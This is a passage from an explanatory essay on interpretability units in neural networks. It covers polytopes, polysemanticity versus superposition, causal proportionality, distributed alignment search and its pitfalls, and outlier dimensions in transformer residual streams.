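In their polytope view, Black and colleagues start from the nonlinearity, as the case for neurons does, but they consider what all the neurons do together.

For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off. If S is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off, the MLP output is DSUx. Inputs with the same on/off pattern have the same S, so the layer multiplies them all by the same matrix, DSU. These inputs fill a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and at each side one neuron switches on or off. The same reasoning extends to a stack of ReLU layers with biases, where each region has its own matrix and constant vector.

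The earlier French and cooking example shows why regions might matter. Neurons A and B were both on for all four kinds of text, so these texts lie in one polytope, where A + B worked as a measure of French. Suppose a piece of computer code gives the two neurons inputs of 6 and −3. The ReLU turns these into 6 and 0, so A + B is 6, the same value that indicated French before. A + B no longer measures French here because the code lies in a different polytope, where B is off.

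This view accounts for the neurons' nonlinearities without making single neurons the units of explanation. What an MLP does to an input depends on which combination of neurons is on, and each neuron contributes one boundary between regions. The disadvantage is that a real layer has too many regions to describe one at a time. Ten ReLUs have up to 1,024 on/off patterns, and each extra neuron can double the count. Black and colleagues therefore have to group neighbouring regions where the network transforms inputs similarly, which brings back the problem of deciding how coarse the units should be. The boundaries are also less definite in current models, because GELU and Swish bend gradually instead of switching at a sharp point.

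### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Superposition in a layer of neurons implies that some of them are polysemantic, because if every neuron responded to only one feature, a layer of 40 neurons couldn't represent more than 40 features. Researchers often treat polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. This happened in the French and cooking example, where the features lay along the diagonals.

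Something similar may have happened in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared explanations based on its neurons with ones based on principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. The explanations based on principal components better reflected what the network does and made more sense to people. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so at least part of the neurons' disadvantage must come from poor alignment, which one can fix without assuming superposition.

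A neuron can also respond to two features because the network has merged them. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have only one dimension for two correlated features, they represent the sum of the two and drop the difference. A neuron along that dimension would respond to both features, but the network would have stored only one quantity.

A neuron might also represent a single concept that people don't recognise. The SoLU researchers considered this for a well-known neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They couldn't rule it out, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together.

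Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons in the narrow sense. Word embeddings and the residual stream can contain more features than dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues (2022) expect a stronger tendency towards superposition there because no nonlinearity encourages features to align with the axes. So evidence of superposition in the residual stream doesn't show that MLP neurons mix features.

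### Cammarata's reply

Cammarata helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, and now argues that the field misread them. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern, extends to a neighbouring pattern, and later extends from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. The usual account is instead that a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together simply because they don't interfere. On that account, which features share a neuron is nearly arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle them before they can study anything.

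Almost any two things can be related somehow, so this claim needs a test that doesn't depend on how inventive the person writing the label is. One test is to watch how responses develop during training. If Cammarata is right, each new response should grow out of an earlier one, as it did for "iy", whereas superposition would allow an unrelated response to appear at any time.

The two accounts also differ about which features should share a neuron. Sharing causes the least interference when features never occur together, so superposition favours combinations like cat faces and car fronts. Generalization favours similar or related features, even if they often occur together. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. These are likely to appear alongside Trump, so combining them in one neuron would be a poor way to avoid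 interference.

Both can occur in the toy models. Elhage and colleagues gave a network three pairs of features that always occurred together. The network merged each pair into one direction when the features were common, but kept all six separate, in superposition, when they were very sparse. Merging is close to what Cammarata describes. So the 2022 paper doesn't predict arbitrary packing everywhere, and the amount in a real network depends on how its features are related and how rare they are.

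### Testing the reply on image models

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found many of the original polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

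If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features to share them, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons. They did not, which is good evidence against superposition as the main explanation for InceptionV1's late layers, but weaker evidence about networks in general. ImageNet, the dataset the classifier trains on, has only 1,000 labels, and the last layer comes just before them, so that layer may not need many more features than it has neurons, whereas a language model has to distinguish far more things.

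Cammarata also revisits the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This matters because superposition is only useful to a network that can recover the stored feature, as the next layer did in the chess example.

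Even in InceptionV1, neurons don't give a complete list of features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers, where many neurons cleanly detect curves at particular orientations. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Two neurons tuned to neighbouring orientations could represent an orientation between them by both being active, so the additional detectors aren't necessarily a sign of arbitrary packing. A researcher who examined neurons one at a time would still miss them.

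### Testing the reply on language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In it, an estimated 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting poles makes sense for gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations have opposite effects. But 90% of poles is a weaker result than 90% of neurons would be, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two single-function poles. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

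*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata and are also at Goodfire, tests related claims more formally. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many separate blocks of MLP neurons. They grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, and found that most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others. Using written descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. This was an easy test, because the comparison was with random text, which usually has nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron reversed 73% of the damage that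 could be undone.

Most of this evidence concerns strong activations, which the SoLU researchers had learned to distrust. Tigges and colleagues answer that weak activations matter little, because setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But that increase isn't negligible. If the loss were around 2, it would rise by about 0.06. In the SoLU study, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 5% of a model's size, so by that rough guide, removing the weak activations would raise the loss as much as shrinking the model by a quarter.

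The result also varies between models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active block of neurons untouched, and when inneratom-ai counted that block, the Tigges model needed about 12% of its active neurons. These are still minorities, but explaining a single token completely could mean describing hundreds of thousands of activations. These measurements don't test the 90% estimate, since a model could need many neurons that each have one clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test it.

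The most direct test is to examine what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron has only one output vector. If a neuron served two unrelated features, as neurons in the toy networks do, that vector would have to point partly towards both, and the neuron would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

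They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". This supports Cammarata's suspicion that the usual tools, which are based only on the text leading up to an activation, make neurons seem more mixed than they are. The 1% figure depends on how well their method recognises the concepts in an output vector, and the method could miss many weak contributions that add up.

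A neuron that is easy to describe may be only part of a feature. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that act together. One group of six, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, but removing any one made almost no difference. Each neuron is easy to describe and shows no sign of also representing unrelated features, but none is the "an" feature by itself. Across all the groups found, small sets of neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The method misses some groups, so the true share could be higher, but the groups it found leave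 most prompts without an explanation of this kind.

Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". How much these exceptions matter depends on what the explanation is for. A summary of a neuron's usual role can often leave out a rare second response. But as the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, part of the field's original purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In those situations, a rare response that the usual description leaves out could be the important one.

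## The case that the right unit depends on what is being explained

On the third view, the choice of unit also depends on what the explanation is for. The argument starts from an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the background is held fixed. Single neurons, groups of neurons and directions can all meet this condition, so it doesn't determine which of them to cite. A further requirement, proportionality, might help decide between them.

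### The pigeon and the shade of red

In "Mental Causation" (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon, Sophie, who has been trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo argues that we should explain the peck by saying the target was red, rather than that it was scarlet. The exact shade made no difference, since Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Saying only that the target was coloured would be too general, since she would have ignored a blue one.

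In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo turns this into a test. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, but coloured doesn't screen off red. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and isn't screened off by any less specific version. In this formulation, a candidate that fails the test isn't a cause of the effect at all.

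James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account, has a milder version. His essay *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two faults. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured is false, because it implies that any colour would have worked. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet is true but leaves out that other reds work too. Such omissions come in degrees, so proportionality does as well.

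Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, adds the idea of conditional irrelevance. Details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they can matter on their own but stop mattering once we fix the value of some coarser variable. The exact shade of the target matters to Sophie, since some shades are red and others aren't. Once we know the target is red, the shade makes no further difference, so we may leave it out.

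Woodward's version lets us leave out the extra detail but doesn't require it. A list of every shade, with a rule stating which ones make Sophie peck, captures the same dependence at greater length. Likewise, a complete neuron-by-neuron account of a network isn't wrong just because it is detailed. Woodward's version therefore supports the claim that neurons aren't the only good units, but not the stronger claim that they are bad ones. The stronger claim needs something closer to Yablo's version.

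### How a neuron can be too coarse or too fine

In the earlier French and cooking example, suppose a later layer makes the network answer in French whenever the activations of neurons A and B add up to 6. If A is 3, the answer is in French when B is 3 but not when B is 1. A's value covers cases with the effect and cases without it, as the target's being coloured does, so a neuron that mixes features is too coarse to cite as the cause.

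A neuron can also be too fine a unit of explanation. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" had a large effect only together. If later layers respond only to the neurons' combined contribution, the exact activation of each is unnecessary detail, because many different sets of six activations would add up to the same contribution and lead to the same next word.

### Finding a variable by rotating the axes

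To apply these ideas to a network, researchers need a way to check whether a proposed variable plays the causal role they think it does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a network. Roughly, an intervention on a variable in the simple model must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

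Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for finding the corresponding part of the network, distributed alignment search (DAS). One of their tasks gives a network two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The method works as follows:

1. Write down a high-level model with named variables. Here one variable records whether the left pair matches, another records whether the right pair matches, and the answer is "true" if the two variables agree.
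2. Choose a layer of the network and a rotation R of its activations. Assign a few of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the coordinates for one variable from the source into the base, rotate back and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention on a subspace.
4. Make the same change in the high-level model, giving the variable the value it has for the source, and compare the two answers.
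5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the answers agree more often, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the variable has only one direction, a unit vector v, step 3 changes the base activations h to h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the vector of source activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of the method that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

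Geiger and colleagues illustrate the role of the rotation with a tiny linear network that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the inputs (p, q) by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first hidden value represented p, replacing it with 0.60, its value for the input (1, 1), should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then 1.54, so the network still answers "false". After we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p, and copying it from the input (1, 1) gives the right answer.

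That network has no nonlinearity, so a defender of neurons could argue that its axes were arbitrary. The network for matching pairs is a better test because it has ReLUs. In its first layer, DAS scored 0.88 with one direction for each variable and 1.00 with eight. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest arrangement that gave each variable its own neurons, the score was 0.73. A direct search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, where chance is about 0.5. The search evidently missed some good groups, since it scored below 0.73, so neurons might do better than these figures suggest. Even so, the variables that best matched the network's behaviour lay off the axes, although its ReLUs gave it a privileged basis.

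DAS could not confirm every hypothesis, even though it was free to rotate the representation. When the high-level model contained only the identity of the first object, DAS scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer. But a perfect score doesn't rule out a more detailed description. In the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "taxi" entails "car". A second rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into parts that stored the identities of the two words.

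These results count against one quick argument for neurons, because they show that researchers can intervene on a direction as a cause even when it isn't privileged. The BERT subspace was in the residual stream, where the architecture makes individual coordinates arbitrary.

### When a chosen subspace misleads

The freedom to choose any subspace is also a danger, because with enough directions available, DAS can partly control the output of a network that never learned a task. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks with random weights, which could only guess the answer to the matching task. In small networks DAS couldn't raise the score above chance, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

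Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how something similar can happen in a trained network. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

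Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and patch along the diagonal between the first two axes, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two inputs differ along this diagonal only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over h₁ and h₂, changing (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the diagonal had carried x.

This can happen in an MLP because many directions in its activations don't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, the down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP activations have no effect on the MLP output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. The model does this using information about which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this information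 in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the relevant later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
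| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and replacing all the MLP activations slightly helped the model. The residual stream direction passed both checks. It was also close to the direction that the name-copying attention heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So the reliable direction was the one in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, unlike the MLP activations. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream being a bottleneck, whereas information can bypass an MLP. They recommend searching in bottlenecks and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

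Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that if we rotate the toy network's hidden layer, it computes x − x + x, and the supposedly misleading direction carries one copy of x. On this reading, the patch reveals a pathway that another pathway normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but doubt that real MLPs are full of strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They still found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that they come from the geometry of the space rather than from anything the MLP has learned.

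Wu and colleagues also argue that the test with the ignored part removed would reject the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives 5, so the third value passes. But the misleading diagonal then passes too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the network is too simple for the test to tell the two apart.

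Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 result because the MLP patch changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without changing the prediction by itself. An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this argument. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 0% on each individual attention head in the layer, including two that earlier work had identified as important, but about 48% on the heads' combined output. A low score for one part is therefore weak evidence that it contributes nothing. Replacing all of this MLP's activations didn't weaken the model's preference, which is better evidence that the MLP isn't involved.

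The two groups agree that the MLP contributes little to this task, and disagree mainly about what to call the direction found in it. But an explanation of what GPT-2 normally does shouldn't cite that direction as the cause, even though patching along it has an effect. Besides an effect from patching, researchers have to show that the network's own activity varies along a direction in a way that later components use. Single neurons have an advantage because the neuron that differs between the two inputs is also the one that produces the effect. Patching a single neuron can still mislead if another neuron normally cancels its effect.

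### One network with two good descriptions

An invented network with two neurons shows how the best unit can change with the question. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The network computes exclusive-or, so y is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
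| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The ReLUs make the neuron axes privileged by architecture. Suppose we ask why y is 1 rather than 0 for the input (0, 1). Citing h₁ = 1 isn't enough, because y would have been −1 if h₂ had also been 1. Citing both neurons' values is too specific, because y would also have been 1 with activations (3, 1), or any others that differ from (1, 0) by a multiple of (2, 1). The proportionate cause is the combination h₁ − 2h₂, which corresponds to the direction (1, −2). Given its value, the value of 2h₁ + h₂ in the last column is conditionally irrelevant. In the pigeon example, h₁ − 2h₂ = 1 corresponds to red and the pair (1, 0) to scarlet.

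Interchange interventions confirm this. The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. If a unit carries the exclusive-or, copying its value from the source to the base should produce the source's output. Copying the component along (1, −2) does so for all 16 pairs, copying h₁ alone for 10, and copying h₂ alone for 6.

The perfect score needs some care because copying along (1, −2) can give neurons values they could never produce. If we copy along this direction from the input (0, 1) into the input (0, 0), the neurons get the values 0.2 and −0.4. The output is 1, as it should be, but a ReLU cannot produce −0.4. Copying single neurons can also create combinations that never occur for any of the four inputs. Copying h₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives one such pair, (2, 0), and an output of 2.

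The neurons are the right units for explaining how the network computes y. No weighted sum of a and b, with or without a constant, can give exclusive-or. For any such sum, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas for exclusive-or the totals are 0 and 2. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step, and for these inputs h₂ provides all of it. The first neuron, h₁, counts the ones, and its ReLU never changes anything because a + b is never negative. The second neuron, h₂, is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. The combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals y, so treating it as the unit would not explain how the network computes y.

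Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises a general worry about proportionality, which is that the interventionist account can favour explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty. Suppose Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at red targets, also pecks when someone tickles her chin. We could then combine the causes and say that she pecked because the target was red or someone tickled her. Woodward replies that if we can change two things independently, we should represent them as separate variables. Otherwise we lose information about what would happen if one of them stopped working. For example, a blindfolded pigeon can still respond to tickling.

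Woodward's reply also gives a reason to keep the two neurons separate. If someone deletes h₂, the network outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), so it now counts the ones in its input. A description in terms of the two neurons predicts this, but one in terms of the single variable h₁ − 2h₂ doesn't.

Causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer either description, because both are exact. One high-level model has a single variable for whether exactly one input is 1, which matches the direction (1, −2). Another has a variable for the number of ones and a variable for whether both inputs are 1, which match h₁ and h₂. Both models give the same output as the network under every interchange intervention. Wu and colleagues expect that sufficiently complex networks will usually have several correct abstractions.

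So defenders of the first two views are partly answering different questions. Those who favor neurons often want to know which parts of an MLP carry out a computation, while those who favor learned directions want to know which variable later layers respond to. The answers can also be compatible. In a deeper network, a neuron in the next layer could take h₁ − 2h₂ as its input and so detect a direction across the neurons of the previous layer.

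But the two views also disagree about facts. If each feature that mattered to later layers had its own neuron, the same units would work for both questions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) and Cammarata disagree about how close real networks come to that. The two sides also compete directly when they explain the same behaviour and compare how many units each needs, and their different purposes don't settle that comparison.

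## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream usually hold values many times larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates from one text to the next. This would be unexpected if the coordinates were arbitrary, as the symmetry argument implies, because a measurement along one of them should then look much like a measurement along a random direction.

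### Six coordinates that upset 8-bit arithmetic

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied these outlier dimensions in *LLM.int8()* because they wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers. A common method scales a set of values so that the largest in magnitude becomes 127 or −127, then rounds each one to a whole number. If the largest value is 60, each step between whole numbers represents about 0.47, and every value below about 0.24 in absolute value becomes zero. One very large coordinate can therefore erase much of the information in the others.

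LLM.int8() counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Outliers were up to 20 times larger than the values in other coordinates. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of token positions with outliers jumped from 35% to 75%. The increase looks gradual, however, when plotted against how well each model predicts text instead of against its size.

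The model depends on these coordinates. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues (2023) distinguished the question of what the outliers are for from the question of why they line up with the coordinate axes. One very large component might be useful to a network, but by symmetry it could lie along any direction, and almost every direction is spread over many coordinates.

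### What random directions would produce

A feature's direction is a vector of length 1, so its squared coordinates add up to 1. With d coordinates, the average square is 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d. The model that Elhage and colleagues studied has 1,280 coordinates, so a feature of strength 100 in a random direction would add or subtract roughly 2.8 in each coordinate instead of adding 100 to a single coordinate.

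If features point in random directions, some coordinates will be larger than others by chance, but the largest of 1,280 Gaussian draws is usually only three to four times their standard deviation. A coordinate 20 times the standard deviation would practically never occur. Adding up many features doesn't change this, because their contributions to a coordinate have random signs.

Counting values above 6 is a crude way to detect outliers, since doubling every activation would change the count. Elhage and colleagues therefore also used kurtosis, which doesn't depend on scale. For one token's vector, with coordinates xᵢ and mean μ, it is

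kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

They averaged this over many tokens. Without a privileged basis, the result should be 3, for the following reasons:

1. If no axes are special, each feature k should have a random direction vₖ.
2. We can generate a random direction by drawing d independent numbers from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length 1. This works because a cloud of such vectors is perfectly round, so it favours no direction. Apart from the overall scale, the coordinates of vₖ are therefore Gaussian draws.
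3. The activation vector is the sum of aₖvₖ over all features, where aₖ is the strength of feature k on this token. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, which is also Gaussian, and every coordinate has the same variance σ².
4. For a Gaussian with mean 0, integration by parts gives E[x⁴] = 3σ²E[x²] = 3σ⁴. Dividing by (σ²)² leaves 3.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 20. That coordinate accounts for about a quarter of the sum of squares but 98% of the sum of fourth powers, and the kurtosis is about 74. A single axis can produce a high kurtosis, so a high value doesn't show that the other axes are special.

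The highest possible kurtosis is about d, the model's width, which makes it hard to compare models of different widths. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models for *From Attention to Activation* and found that average kurtosis, excluding the first token of each text, rose from 78 at 60 million parameters to 352 at 1.4 billion.

A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that a basis is unprivileged. If each coordinate carried its own feature and the features' strengths followed a Gaussian, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues doubt that this is common, because they expect many features to be sparse. If each feature is present on a fraction p of tokens and has a Gaussian strength when present, the average square is pσ² and the average fourth power is 3pσ⁴. The kurtosis is then 3/p, or 30 for features present on one token in ten. The test would therefore easily detect sparse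 features on their own axes, but it could miss features that are active on nearly every token.

### Looking for the cause

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and ran it on about 131,000 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once, and the number grew in later layers. We can't compare this directly with the six coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues found, because Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate even if it had only one large value.

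The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The high value must therefore have come from the particular axes, so something in the model or its training was breaking the symmetry.

They first considered LayerNorm as a possible cause, because its separate gain for each coordinate singles out the coordinate axes. But the RMSNorm model described earlier, with its single shared gain, had tails as heavy as the original's or slightly heavier, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes can't be the cause. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also found outliers with every normalising step they tried, and the strongest appeared with a version that had no learned gains. Kaul and colleagues found that replacing separate gains with a shared one lowered the kurtosis from 230 to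 140. Outliers therefore form without separate gains, though separate gains may strengthen them in some set-ups.

Normalisation might still contribute in a way unrelated to the axes. He and colleagues also designed a transformer without the usual normalising steps, and its outliers were much weaker. Its kurtosis reached only about 20, while that of a standard model was at times up to four orders of magnitude higher. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these values aren't comparable with the others here.

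Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, suggest that a network can use an outlier coordinate to control the size of the rest of the vector. A large coordinate increases the number that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks all the other coordinates. For example, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 10) into about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2). In one of their models, RMSNorm's gain on the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004 while most gains stayed near 1, so the outlier had little direct effect after normalisation.

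A network might use a large component to shrink the rest of the vector during normalization, but that wouldn't explain why the component lies on a coordinate axis. RMSNorm's scaling factor depends only on the vector's length, so a large component along a diagonal would shrink the rest just as well. The next weight matrix could then remove that component, much as a small gain suppresses a coordinate.

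Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had proposed a different cause, the limited precision of floating-point numbers. When a small number is added to a large one, rounding can erase the small one. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 0.5 gives 2,048. A network might therefore benefit from keeping a large feature in its own coordinate, separate from small ones. But rotating the weights of the trained RMSNorm model had barely changed its loss. This rules out the idea that a trained model needs aligned outliers to predict accurately, but not the possibility that rounding errors in the gradients push outliers onto the axes during training.

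To test that possibility, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every block rotates the stream by the same matrix before using it and reverses the rotation before adding its output. In the independent-rotations model, every input from the stream and every output to it has its own random rotation. Neither change affects which functions the network can represent, and both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

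Normally, the network stores and adds up vectors in the residual stream using the same coordinates in which the blocks compute. The rotations separate these two sets of coordinates, and the table shows the kurtosis in each.

| Model | Residual stream | Rotated vectors entering the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Original (no rotations) | Far above 3 | Not applicable |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the original |
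| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

If limited precision caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the stream's own coordinates, because the network adds large numbers to small ones there. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared in the blocks' coordinates instead. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, though they don't claim it is conclusive.

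The independent-rotations model shows that a single block has only a small effect. Each block's axes are random directions relative to the other blocks' axes, so the blocks can't build up a large value on a common axis.

These two models are consistent with the damage that Dettmers and colleagues caused by deleting outliers, because kurtosis doesn't detect a large component that lies along a random direction. The shared-rotation model still has its large components, but they are spread over many of the stream's coordinates. The deletions showed that a model needs these components, and the rotations showed that they don't have to lie on the stream's axes.

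That left the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the optimizer used for most transformers, scales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. In the shared-rotation model, the weights are stored in the blocks' coordinates, where the outliers appeared.

Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. Adam was the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation they knew of, but they couldn't exclude an unidentified mechanism. They suggested the most direct test, training the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but didn't run it. SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient in any rotated coordinate system. Caples and Neuhaus later ran this test on a smaller model in *Adam optimizer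 causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024) and found no outliers.

### Extreme values at the first token

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as single values that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 values for a short text, with the largest around 2,000 and a median of 0.2. These massive activations occurred in two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. An outlier dimension, as Dettmers and colleagues define it, is large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions and the 13B version has 25, and none of these dimensions contains massive activations.

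*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one or two early blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, an early MLP greatly amplifies any input along one particular direction and writes the result to a few coordinates. Later blocks only add to the stream, so these values remain until blocks near the end add similar values with the opposite sign.

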